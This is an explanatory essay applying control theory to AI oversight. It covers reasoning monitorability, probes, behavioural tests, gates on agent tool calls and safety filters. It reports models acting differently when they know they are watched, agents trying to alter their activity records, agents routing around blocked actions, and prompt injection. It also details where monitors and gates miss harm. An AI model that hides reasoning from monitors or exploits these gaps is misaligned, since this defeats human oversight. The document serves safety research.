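Some changes to a model's architecture have a similar effect. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times, so it does more computation between visible tokens. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) measured monitorability at different loop depths on eight tasks. The amount of visible text stayed about the same on most tasks, and changes in its length did not explain the changes in monitorability. An inspector who checks only the length of the text could therefore miss a change in how much it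 reveals. The theorem of Liu and colleagues still applies to looped models because the window still holds everything that passes from one token to the next, so adding loops can make a model harder to monitor without making it less reconstructible.

Training can also affect the reasoning text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes several ways this can happen. A developer may reward reasoning that looks good, or reward only the final answers, which can still affect the reasoning because the same weights produce both. Using a monitor to choose which models to keep can add to the problem. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, 10 of which misbehave, and a monitor that reads their reasoning catches 8 of the 10. If the developer discards those 8, the remaining 92 are safer on average. But the monitor catches neither of the 2 that still misbehave, although its measured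 detection rate was 80 percent.

OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimization pressure on its models' reasoning, but has accidentally applied some. It investigated the incident and concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence fairly convincing and estimated that it removed 80 percent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

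Models also differ from the classical picture in that their readings can depend on whether they have information about the sensor. According to AISI, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网科技 also reports. In a linear system, known inputs never reduce what the readings reveal, but here one sentence of input does.

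Control engineers have a theory for readings disturbed by unknown inputs. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) examines when an observer can recover a chosen quantity, such as a fault indicator, even though these inputs affect both the state and the measurements. If an unknown influence can shift the cart's speedometer by any amount, the reading is useless by itself. A second speedometer that the influence cannot reach solves the problem. But if the overseer doesn't know which of the two is affected, a disagreement shows only that something is wrong, and the overseer needs a third speedometer to tell which reading to trust.

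The evidence is mixed. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter their own activity records, but their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and the evaluation group METR found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning. Training may also be able to restore monitorability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They tested three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons, such as training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The reward doesn't require a monitor, so it doesn't directly teach a model to evade one. But reasoning can predict an output well and still leave out why the model produced it, so this training probably restores monitorability only in part.

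### Probes and behavioral tests

An overseer can use evidence other than what a model writes. A probe is a small classifier that checks the model's activations for patterns associated with, for example, deception. Behavioral tests put the model in a prepared situation and record what it does. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes and passes suspicious cases to a model for review, then to investigating agents, and finally to people. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic.

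Probes do not require the model to write anything. But they are trained on labeled examples, and their error rates on those examples may not hold for other kinds of misbehavior. Monitors that read text have the same problem. When AISI built one to find cheating in its evaluations, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated the misses from cases that people had found by hand. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. The estimate of misses cannot include cases that both the people and the monitor overlooked.

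Behavioral tests may not show how a model acts in real use, because the model may suspect it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses test awareness as a limit on what its own tests can establish. In one of AISI's tests before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs. A model can consider this without behaving differently, but if its behavior does change, tests can understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the runs in which it does not suspect a test, and never in the others. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of runs, 1,000 test runs will contain about 4 cases of misbehavior. In real use, where it rarely suspects a test, the rate would be close to 10 percent, or about 25 times higher.

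Several imperfect sensors can be much better than one if they fail on different cases. If a reasoning monitor misses 20 percent of harmful runs and a probe misses 30 percent, together they miss only 6 percent when their errors are independent, but 20 percent when the probe misses everything the reasoning monitor misses. A developer who reports only the two separate rates leaves out the most important figure, which is the share of harmful runs that both miss.

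### Coverage, detection and delay

Monitorability has several parts, and it helps to measure them separately. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring through reasoning as a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm. It proposes publishing an indicator for each condition, so that readers can see where in the chain monitoring first failed. Developers also face some pressure to report such results. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report them, and that under the EU's code of practice the report goes to the AI Office.

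Any monitor, whether it reads text, actions or activations, could be measured by three quantities. The simplest is the share of runs it sees at all. In spring 2026, according to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover less than 0.1 percent of its internal coding-agent traffic. That total excluded reinforcement learning runs, which METR later reported OpenAI had not been monitoring when outside tests of the system began. In October 2026 OpenAI said that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

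Even an accurate coverage figure can mislead if harmful runs are unevenly spread. Out of a million runs, 99.9 percent coverage leaves 1,000 unseen. If 100 of the million runs are harmful and 50 of those are unseen, no monitor can catch more than half of the harmful runs. A coverage figure is therefore most useful when it comes with a description of the runs it leaves out.

A monitor's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate, since a monitor that flags every run will catch every harmful one. The table uses invented but plausible figures for one monitor at three settings, checking a million runs of which 100 are harmful.

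| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Harmful runs flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 9,999 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 70 | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 40% | 40 | about 100 |

If the staff can check 1,100 alarms, the middle setting is the best of the three, because they can check every alarm and will find all 70 harmful runs that were flagged. At the most sensitive setting they can check only about one alarm in nine, and if they choose at random they will find about 10 harmful runs. Developers who want to compare monitors should therefore fix the false-alarm rate at a level their reviewers can handle and report the detection rate at that level.

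The last quantity is the delay between the start of a harmful action and the alarm. Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes to do something irreversible, and a monitor with a detection rate of 100 percent reviews all activity once an hour. If the action starts at a random moment, only a third of the monitor's alarms will come within those 20 minutes, and fewer still will be in time if staff need a few minutes to respond. In control terms, an alarm is useful only if it arrives while the system is still in its recoverable set, with enough time left to act on it.

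## Blocking individual actions of an AI agent

An AI agent affects the outside world mainly through tool calls, which are requests to other software to read a file, send an email or make a payment. A program between the model and its tools can allow or refuse each call before it takes effect, so it doesn't depend on an alarm arriving in time. The closest branch of control theory is supervisory control, which the engineers Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s for systems such as factories and communication networks.

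### Which rules a supervisor can enforce

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a system by the sequences of events it can produce. A supervisor watches the events and decides at each point which ones may come next. It can forbid some events, such as a machine taking a new part, but not others, such as a machine breaking down. It may also be unable to see some events. In the basic theory the supervisor can't make events happen, but newer work such as *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) also allows it to do that.

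In this theory, "controllable" describes a rule rather than a machine. Let L be the set of all event sequences the system can produce, including unfinished ones. K is the set of sequences that the rule permits, and K̄ also includes every beginning of such a sequence. Σu is the set of events that nobody can block. The rule is controllable if

K̄Σu ∩ L ⊆ K̄

The left side takes every permitted beginning, adds one event that nobody can block, and keeps the results that can occur. These results must all be permitted too, so that no unblockable event leads out of the permitted behavior.

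If the supervisor observes every event, it can restrict the system to exactly the sequences in K̄ if and only if K is controllable. This property of K is closer to the recoverable set than to formal controllability, because it concerns staying within limits whichever uncontrolled events occur.

Ramadge and Wonham show that when a rule fails the test, K always has a largest part that passes, which they call the supremal controllable sublanguage. It leaves the system as much freedom as the rule safely allows. Sometimes it is empty, and then no supervisor can enforce the rule. If the system has m states and the rule needs n, a computer can find this largest part in at most mn rounds of deletion. But m grows quickly as components are added. Ten components with three states each have 59,049 combined states.

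### An agent with a secret file

Suppose an agent reads either a secret file (s) or a public one (p). It can then upload the file to a website (u), where an outsider can copy it (c). The gate can block the upload, but nobody can block the copying, and for now the gate cannot block the reading. The rule is that the secret file is never copied. The table shows what the rule permits and what the gate can safely allow.

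| Events so far | Permitted by the rule | Allowed if the gate sees which file | Allowed if the gate sees only "read" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes | yes |
| s | yes | yes | yes |
| s, u | yes | no | no |
| s, u, c | no | no | no |
| p | yes | yes | yes |
| p, u | yes | yes | no |
| p, u, c | yes | yes | no |

The rule forbids only the fourth row. But once a secret is on the website, an outsider can copy it, and the gate cannot stop this. The rule is therefore not controllable, and the gate has to block the upload of secret files even though the rule does not forbid uploading them. A gate that only compared each action with the rule would allow the upload.

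The last column is stricter because the gate's log records "read" for both files. The two histories then look the same, but an upload is safe after only one of them. A rule is observable if histories that look the same to the supervisor always require the same decision about the next event. Like functional observability, this requires much less than working out the whole state. A supervisor with partial information can exactly enforce a rule if and only if the rule is both controllable and observable. The gate in the example has to block every upload, including the harmless ones.

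If the gate can also deny access to the secret file, another solution is to block that access and allow every upload. Neither solution permits everything the other does, and combining them brings the original problem back. With partial information, there may be no single answer that leaves the most freedom, so someone has to decide whether the agent needs the secrets or the uploads more. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) explains that merging two observable rules can produce one that is not observable, and that theorists introduced a stricter property, normality, for this reason. A rule is normal if the visible record alone shows whether a sequence is permitted. A largest controllable and normal part always exists, but in the example it blocks every upload, which may not be the solution the agent's owner would have picked.

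### Gates for language-model agents

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language in which users write rules that software enforces while an agent runs. Several later systems work similarly, and most of them check calls against rules without modeling what can happen next.

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies the theory of Ramadge and Wonham directly. The agent may propose any call, and the gate may refuse it. Tool results, human decisions and outside incidents count as events that the gate cannot block. The paper tracks what has happened with a Petri net, a diagram in which actions use up and produce marks. Each deployment uses up one approval mark, so the agent can never deploy more often than people have approved. If the software only stored the word "approved", an attacker could make the agent use the same approval twice.

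Gu and Zhu's main example is an agent that tests a software patch, gets approval and rolls the patch out. An incident can freeze all releases at any time, and nothing may go live during a freeze. If a rollout finishes by itself once started, an incident can always occur before it finishes, and their computation shows that no safe supervisor can then allow any deployment. Adding a separate "publish" step that the gate can refuse solves the problem. That version has 32 states, and the supervisor has to exclude only the two in which a release went live during a freeze.

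The rollout has the same structure as the upload of the secret file. To check any agent for this structure, an inspector could find the last step that somebody can still refuse before each irreversible effect, and check whether the gate has the information it needs at that step. In the release example, this check led to a change in the deployment software, which training the agent would not have achieved.

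Gu and Zhu also simulated prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent reads. A script acted as the agent and tried to deploy without approval in up to half of its steps. The gate stopped every such attempt, whereas a simulated classifier that missed 10 or 30 percent of the injected requests let some through. The simulation shows what the gate does once an attack has misled the agent, but not how often a real model would be misled. It also included no incidents, so it tested the approval marks and not the supervisor's ability to look ahead.

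Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, tested a gate on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They turned written procedures into small automata that check every tool call. They tested the agent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The table shows how many permitted tasks the agent completed and in how many forbidden tasks it correctly did not act.

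| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| Automata check each call | 90% | 98% |

The second language model was as safe as the automata but refused so much that the agent became almost useless. Putting the procedure in the agent's prompt worked fairly well with the larger model. With the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94 to 45 percent, but it stayed at 98 percent with the automata. The difference was larger for long procedures. When a task had ten or more constraints, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed only 18 percent of permitted tasks, while the one with the automata completed at least 77 percent.

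SOPBench suits this kind of gate because its procedures are explicit and a program can check each condition. The results would probably be worse for rules like "be fair to the applicant".

### The price in lost work

Many of the other tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace. It hides an attacker's instructions in emails, web pages and other text that the agent reads. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports the latest figures for Progent, a system that limits which tools an agent may use and with which arguments. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tests a gateway that checks where each action sends data and whether the action fits the user's request. *Sapien* (2026) describes a gate that keeps a record of earlier actions and uses rules written automatically for each task. *aiAuthZ* (2026) includes a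 test of a strict list of approved payees.

| Gate | Attacks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | completion fell from 79.4% to 76.3% |
| Xiao and colleagues | success rate fell from 47.7% to 11.1% | completion fell from 72.6% to 71.8% |
| *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* | gateway blocked 523 of 588 attacker goals | 91 of 97 stayed possible |
| *Sapien* | – | agents completed 1 to 5 fewer of 97 |
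| *aiAuthZ* | success rate was 0% with and without the gate | completion fell from 100% to 80% |

These rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests used different models, attacks and numbers of tasks. Xiao and colleagues and *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* also replayed recorded or prescribed actions, so their figures don't reflect what an agent would do after a refusal. Overall, a gate with well-fitted rules seems to reduce the ordinary work an agent completes on AgentDojo by only a few percentage points. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a somewhat larger loss, 8.6 points, for rules that the surrounding infrastructure enforces.

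In the test in the last row of the table, the gate blocked one legitimate payment because the payee was new. The two 2026 models had already resisted every attack without the gate, so on this test it only did harm. But there were only 20 attack cases per model, and an attack that works one time in ten has a 12 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row. A company that handles thousands of payments can't conclude from this test that it needs no gate.

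Coding agents can lose much more when some of their actions are blocked. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents on 89 programming tasks, first without restrictions and then with limits on network access, file changes and system privileges. The operating system enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 percent. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate and a cost increase of only 21 percent.

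Seven of the 89 tasks had become impossible because they required something the limits forbade. Failing all seven can lower an agent's score by at most 7.9 points, so more than half of Sonnet 5's loss came on tasks it could still have solved. Some of that loss occurred because graders rejected valid solutions. But the agents also ran out of time or delivered wrong solutions more often, which suggests that they handled unexplained obstacles badly.

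Telling an agent why its action was blocked may help, but it isn't always enough. When Xiao and colleagues' gate blocks a call, it returns the rule that applied and, where possible, the step the agent should take first. In healthcare tasks the agent still often didn't try again, and its success rate fell from 90 to 83 percent.

Classical supervisory control doesn't model this reaction. In the theory, a blocked event doesn't happen, whereas an agent receives an error message and makes a new proposal, which takes time and money. Gu and Zhu show that the least restrictive supervisor can therefore hinder an agent the most. Suppose an agent can finish a task directly or through an intermediate state that is safe in itself, and chooses each half the time. In the intermediate state, it asks for a forbidden action nine times out of ten. The agent needs six model calls on average to finish if the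 supervisor lets it enter the intermediate state, but two if the supervisor keeps it out. These figures assume that the agent's odds don't change after a refusal, which may not hold for real agents.

A gate can also improve an agent's work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes tasks in which a wrong action silently damages a record and makes the task impossible to finish. Blocking the action keeps the task solvable, so the gate improves both safety and the success rate.

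For a fair comparison, testers would have to report more than one rate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes counting blocked requests, violations that got through and permitted plans that the gate wrongly rejected, and recording how often the gate interrupts the user. It adds that an agent might never use an excessive permission during a normal run, so a test without violations doesn't prove that the permissions are tight enough.

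### Where the theory fits agents well

For learned systems, the main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require modeling what happens inside the policy. The theory treats the agent as a source of events and covers every sequence it might propose, so the guarantee is the same whether a bad proposal comes from a mistake, an attacker or the model's own aims. The guarantee still holds after retraining, as long as the tools stay the same. Prompts and steering vectors don't give this guarantee, because their effect depends on how the model responds.

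In exchange, the designers have to model everything around the policy. For the ISO/IEC state diagrams, they only need to list the system's modes, but here they also need to know which events can follow which and who can stop each one.

### An incomplete list of events

The gate protects the secret file only if "upload" covers every way of getting it out. An agent might also paste the text into a web search, attach it to an email or hide it in the name of a file it shares. Gu and Zhu's safety proof similarly assumes that every action with consequences passes through the gate and that every outside event that matters reaches it. The proof doesn't apply if the agent can bypass the gate by calling the deployment service from a command line, or if the software mistakes a command to delete the live database for one to delete a test copy. Gu and Zhu consider this translation from commands to events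 the part most likely to go wrong in practice.

Designers can respond by blocking every action that isn't on the list of allowed actions, and by giving the tools' passwords only to a trusted program, so that the agent can't use a tool without going through that program. The limits in Davidovich and colleagues' tests also applied to every program that an agent started. These measures don't help with outside events. If nobody reports an incident to the gate, it will allow a release during the freeze. Gu and Zhu suggest that the gate could check with the source of the freeze before each release, which works for incidents that somebody has anticipated.

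Writing the rules also takes a lot of work, and gaps are likely. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a language model to translate written policies into formal permission rules, which other software verifies. On a medical benchmark, these rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier handwritten rules. Verification can find contradictions, but it cannot establish that a rule matches the policy's intended meaning, so people still need to read the rules. Automatically written rules can also be too strict. According to *Sapien*, its rules often block legitimate work because the model that writes them doesn't see the actual data and guesses wrongly how the task will go.

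### Harm inside an allowed action

An agent's action can be harmful even when the recipient is legitimate, for example if an email to the right person contains the wrong text. The gateway in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* blocked 99 percent of attacker goals in the office and banking tasks, but only 75 percent in Slack and 66 percent in travel. In the travel attacks it missed, the attacker wanted the agent to write a hotel review or make a calendar entry. Both are normal actions for a travel assistant, and neither sends anything to a suspicious address.

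Of the attacks that got past Xiao and colleagues' gate, 82 percent involved no harmful tool call. Some only distracted the agent and others made it give the user a false answer, which no gate on tool calls can stop. In the remaining 18 percent, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values.

The usual response is to track where data comes from instead of judging its content. Xiao and colleagues' gate treats an address as untrusted if it first appeared in something the agent read and the user never mentioned it. In the file example, the gate could treat everything the agent writes after opening the secret file as secret. It would then block a paraphrase as reliably as a copy, without having to interpret either, but it would also block harmless messages unrelated to the file.

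Tracking the origin of data can't always separate legitimate actions from harmful ones. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* reports six ordinary tasks as wrongly blocked, and five of them were requests to invite someone to Slack using an email address from a web page. An attacker's address would also come from a web page. This gate can't distinguish the two cases, so the rule is not observable and the gate has to block both or allow both.

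### Harm from many harmless steps

A series of actions can do damage even if each one is acceptable. This is less of a problem for supervisory control than for simple permission lists, because supervisory control theory deals with whole sequences of actions. Suppose a bank limits each payment to $1,000 and an agent makes ten payments of $900 to the same person. A gate that keeps a running total for each recipient and day can enforce a daily cap exactly, as Ray (2026) shows in *What Can Be Enforced?*. But if the agent sends $900 to each of ten people who work together, the gate can stop this only if someone anticipated it and added another rule.

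*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that monitors for running agents guarantee safety only one or a few steps ahead. It also reports that some agents found a different unsafe route after a gate blocked the direct one. A supervisor in Ramadge and Wonham's sense would have blocked those routes in advance if its model had included them. Nobody has a model that complete for an agent that can freely choose websites and programs. This kind of supervisor therefore suits narrow workflows, like releasing software or issuing refunds, better than an assistant that may do anything on a computer.

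A gate can prevent forbidden events, but even with a perfect model it can't ensure that required ones happen later. In Ray's example, every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent requests a payment, the gate can't determine whether the confirmation will come. If the gate blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have followed the rule, but if it allows the payment, it can't reverse it.

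### When "secret" needs a judge

The file example assumes that the gate can distinguish secret files from public ones. It can if the files carry reliable labels. If it has to determine from the text whether a file contains personal data, it needs a classifier, and the guarantee then depends on the classifier's error rates. Ray treats these cases separately. A gate can enforce a rule perfectly when it has exact facts, but when it relies on a fallible judge, it has to trade missed violations against false refusals, as a monitor does with its alarms. The information available sets a limit on this trade-off that no method can beat.

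Blocking more hostile requests can mean refusing many more legitimate ones. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* also tested its rules with a risk score. At the strictest threshold, the rules stopped 99.9 percent of hostile requests but refused 90 percent of legitimate ones. At the threshold for normal use, they stopped 75 percent of hostile requests and refused 5 percent of legitimate ones.

Small error rates also add up over many attempts. If a classifier misses 5 percent of secret files and its errors are independent, an agent that tries to upload 20 of them has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. An attacker can improve those odds by rewording the text until the classifier accepts it. Ray warns that error rates measured on ordinary requests don't apply to such attacks.

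Companies can avoid some of this by labeling files when people create them, for example by treating everything in the personnel folder as secret. The gate then has an exact fact to check, though it will also block harmless files saved in that folder. For unlabeled files, the gate could block all uploads or send doubtful cases to a person, whose mistakes then count toward the system's error rate.

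## Keeping a learned controller inside a safe region

Refusing a command helps less when the AI system controls something that is already moving. When a gate refuses a payment, the money stays where it is, but a delivery robot rolling at 2 m/s keeps rolling if its next command never arrives. An overseer therefore has to step in while the robot still has room to stop.

This overseer needs there to be some input that can still keep the robot from causing harm, wherever the robot is now. Formal controllability asks for more than this, because it requires that inputs can steer the robot to any state, including the inside of a shop window. The requirement also differs from stabilizability, which concerns whether a system can settle, since a robot may keep moving all day without hurting anyone.

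### The recoverable set

A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in the set, some input keeps the system inside it. To apply this to safety, someone must first list the failure states, such as every position off the road. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that a safe set for unlimited operation is then a control-invariant set that contains no failure state. The largest such set contains every state from which the system can still avoid failure. If the input must also work against every allowed disturbance, the largest set is the recoverable set.

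For the variable that doubles at each step, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with u between −1 and 1, the interval from −1 to 1 is control invariant, because even at x = 1 the input −1 gives 1 again. Suppose harm occurs when x goes above 10 or below −10. If x starts at 1.1, it passes 10 at the seventh step even with the strongest correction, so harm is unavoidable from the start, although x stays below 10 for the first six steps.

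A disturbance of up to 0.4 in either direction, acting after the overseer has chosen u, shrinks the recoverable set to the interval from −0.6 to 0.6. If the disturbance can reach 0.6, no state is recoverable, even though the overseer's input is still stronger, because the system doubles each error before the overseer can respond to it.

The cautious approach is to assume the worst possible disturbance at every step. The alternative is to accept a small probability of failure. Both approaches require knowing what disturbances can occur, because a proof that covers disturbances of up to 0.4 does not guarantee safety if one of 0.6 occurs.

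### Two meters to stop, or twelve

Suppose the delivery robot brakes at 1 m/s². From 2 m/s it needs two seconds to stop, at an average speed of 1 m/s, so it travels 2 m. If the stop command takes effect late, the robot covers another 2 m for every second of delay. For a speed v, a delay τ and braking b, the stopping distance is

vτ + v²/(2b)

The last column of the table gives the highest speed, rounded down, at which the robot can still stop for a wall 4 m ahead.

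| Delay before braking | Distance during the delay | Total stopping distance at 2 m/s | Highest safe speed 4 m from a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 2 m | 2.82 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1 m | 3 m | 2.37 m/s |
| 5 s | 10 m | 12 m | 0.74 m/s |

If someone presses the stop button when the robot is 4 m from the wall, a half-second delay lets the robot stop with a meter to spare. With a five-second delay, it hits the wall three seconds before it would start to brake. The button and brakes are the same in both cases, and a stop requirement without a time limit, like the one in Article 14, applies equally to both systems. The operator could still make the system with the longer delay safe by limiting the robot to 0.74 m/s near walls.

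Disturbances add to the distance the robot needs. If a pedestrian walks toward it at 1.5 m/s, the gap closes by another 1.5 m every second until the robot stops. The system with the half-second delay then needs 6.75 m, and the one with the five-second delay needs 22.5 m.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter is software that sits between a learned policy and the machine. It has a monitor that checks whether a proposed action keeps the system in the safe set, a fallback policy that can keep it there, and a rule for when the fallback takes over.

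Suppose the robot's policy issues a command every 0.1 seconds, the brakes respond at once, and each command is to continue toward a wall at 2 m/s. At 2.3 m from the wall, the monitor predicts that one more step will leave 2.1 m. That is enough to stop, so the filter lets the command through. At 2.1 m, another step would leave 1.9 m, which is too little to stop. The filter therefore brakes, and the robot stops 10 cm from the wall.

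Every action the filter permits leads to a state from which the fallback still works. As in supervisory control, the guarantee holds even for a policy that steers the robot toward the wall, provided the model of the robot and its surroundings is accurate.

The filter can also override a person. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), a professional driver was told to steer a full-size electric car out of a marked corridor. Near the edge, the filter often reversed the driver's steering instead of just weakening it.

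### Working backward from harm

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the recoverable set by working backward from the failure states. For the doubling variable without disturbances, failure begins above 10. Any value above 5.5 leads above 10 in one step, even with the strongest correction, since 2 × 5.5 − 1 = 10. Any value above 3.25 leads above 5.5, and any value above 2.125 leads above 3.25. The boundary approaches 1, the edge of the recoverable set, as the calculation continues.

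The full method also computes how much room is left. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to failure, counted as negative once failure has occurred. The value V(x) is the smallest distance the system will ever have if the overseer always chooses the best input u and the disturbance w is always the worst one. It satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state) }

The future margin V is the smaller of the present margin and the best margin the overseer can secure from the next state. The recoverable set consists of the states where V is at least zero. For the robot moving at speed v toward a wall at distance d, V is the gap that full braking would leave, d − v²/2. At 3 m and 2 m/s, this gap is 1 m.

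For systems that change continuously, the recursion becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi differential equation. Computers usually solve it on a grid of states, which quickly becomes too large as variables are added. With 100 points per variable, the grid for the robot's distance and speed has 10,000 points, but the grid for a race car that Wang and colleagues describe with five variables has 10 billion. For systems with many variables, they recommend training a neural network to approximate V or a similar function, so the safety boundary is also learned.

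### The barrier inequality

A control barrier function is a less demanding tool, because it can describe any safe set and not only the largest one. An engineer chooses a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter then keeps to the inequality

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly h may fall, and on the edge it may not fall at all. A system that starts inside the set and always obeys the inequality therefore never leaves it.

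For the robot, let h = d − v²/2, the gap that full braking would leave. The distance d shrinks at the rate v. If u is the robot's acceleration, v²/2 changes at the rate vu, so h changes at the rate −v − vu. Putting this into the inequality and dividing by v gives

u ≤ αh/v − 1

With α = 0.5 and the robot moving at 2 m/s, h is 4 at 6 m from the wall and the limit on u is 0, so the robot may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 3 m, h is 1 and the robot must brake at 0.75 m/s² or more. At 2 m, h is 0 and it must brake at the full 1 m/s². If the policy already brakes hard enough, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change that satisfies the inequality. The robot slows down gradually, whereas a filter that acts only at the last moment brakes hard and can make a machine jerk repeatedly at the edge of the safe region.

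The inequality is easy to apply once someone has found a suitable h, but Wang and colleagues point out that there is no universal method for finding one. The distance to the wall doesn't work as h here, because a robot 1 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s can no longer avoid the crash, even though its distance is still positive.

### Filters on learned robot arms

Vision-language-action models are learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) put a barrier filter around one such model, π0.5, without retraining it. The filter represents the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids and a nearby object as a sixth, and adjusts each command to keep the arm away from the object. Agarwal counted a collision when the object was displaced by more than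 1 mm.

In simulations with six patterns of object motion, including one in which the object stood still, the filter lowered the collision rate from 65.6 to 27.3 percent. With an earlier filter, which protects only the gripper and locates the object once at the start, the rate was 35.7 percent. The arm completed its task without a collision in 50.4 percent of runs with the new filter, compared with 29.4 percent without a filter. A real arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

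The collision rate is still far from zero because the proof assumes a stationary object, exact measurements and a command that satisfies the inequality at every moment. When no such command exists, a fallback is most needed, but this filter has none and sends the policy's original command.

Delay mattered here too. In one set of simulations where the object moved away at 5 cm/s, the collision rate was 23 to 25 percent as long as the filter updated the object's position at least once a second. It rose to 28 percent with an update every two seconds and to 30 percent with one every four seconds, about the same as with no updates.

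A stricter filter can prevent more collisions without increasing the share of tasks completed safely. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that protected the whole arm and whatever it was holding. It raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1 to 91.2 percent, compared with 73.0 percent for a filter that protected only the gripper. But 52.1 percent of runs were both successful and collision-free with the stricter filter, compared with 54.4 percent with the simpler one, a difference within the margin of error. Some tasks failed after the filter had pushed the arm off its planned path. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes a likely reason for this. Overrides can bring a policy into situations that were rare in its training.

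### Barriers inside a language model

Nosrati and colleagues hope for language models that are "as trustworthy and robust as their electromechanical counterparts". Several groups have tried to achieve this by applying reachability analysis and barrier functions to a model's activations.

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat a language model's activations at one layer as the state and offensive text as failure. They define the safety margin as 0.5 minus the probability that the text is offensive, which they estimate with a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. A small neural network learns to predict the lowest value this margin will reach before the reply ends. When the prediction is too low, a filter tries small random changes to the activations and keeps the one with the highest predicted margin.

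The experiments used five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. On average, the monitor flagged offensive replies 7 to 10 tokens in advance. For prompts that had produced offensive replies, steering made 54 to 85 percent of the replies inoffensive, depending on the model. Of two earlier methods, SaP made 12 to 40 percent inoffensive and RE-Control 17 to 48 percent.

The network predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, so it does not compute the recoverable set. In the delivery robot, it would raise the alarm whenever the robot's present course leads to a wall, even one 50 m away. Such an alarm can be useful, but it doesn't show whether a correction is still possible or which one would work.

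In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) use the barrier inequality instead. They train classifiers to separate activations from harmful and harmless replies, and treat each classifier's score as h. When a score falls on the harmful side of the boundary, the filter computes the smallest change to the activations that satisfies the inequality. They trained it on 320 harmful behaviors and tested it on 80 others, using the same nine attack methods for both. They also tested it against an attack that adapts to the defense and was not used in training. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

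| Model | Nine attacks, no filter | Nine attacks, SaP | Nine attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no filter | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74 | 20 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62 | 25 |

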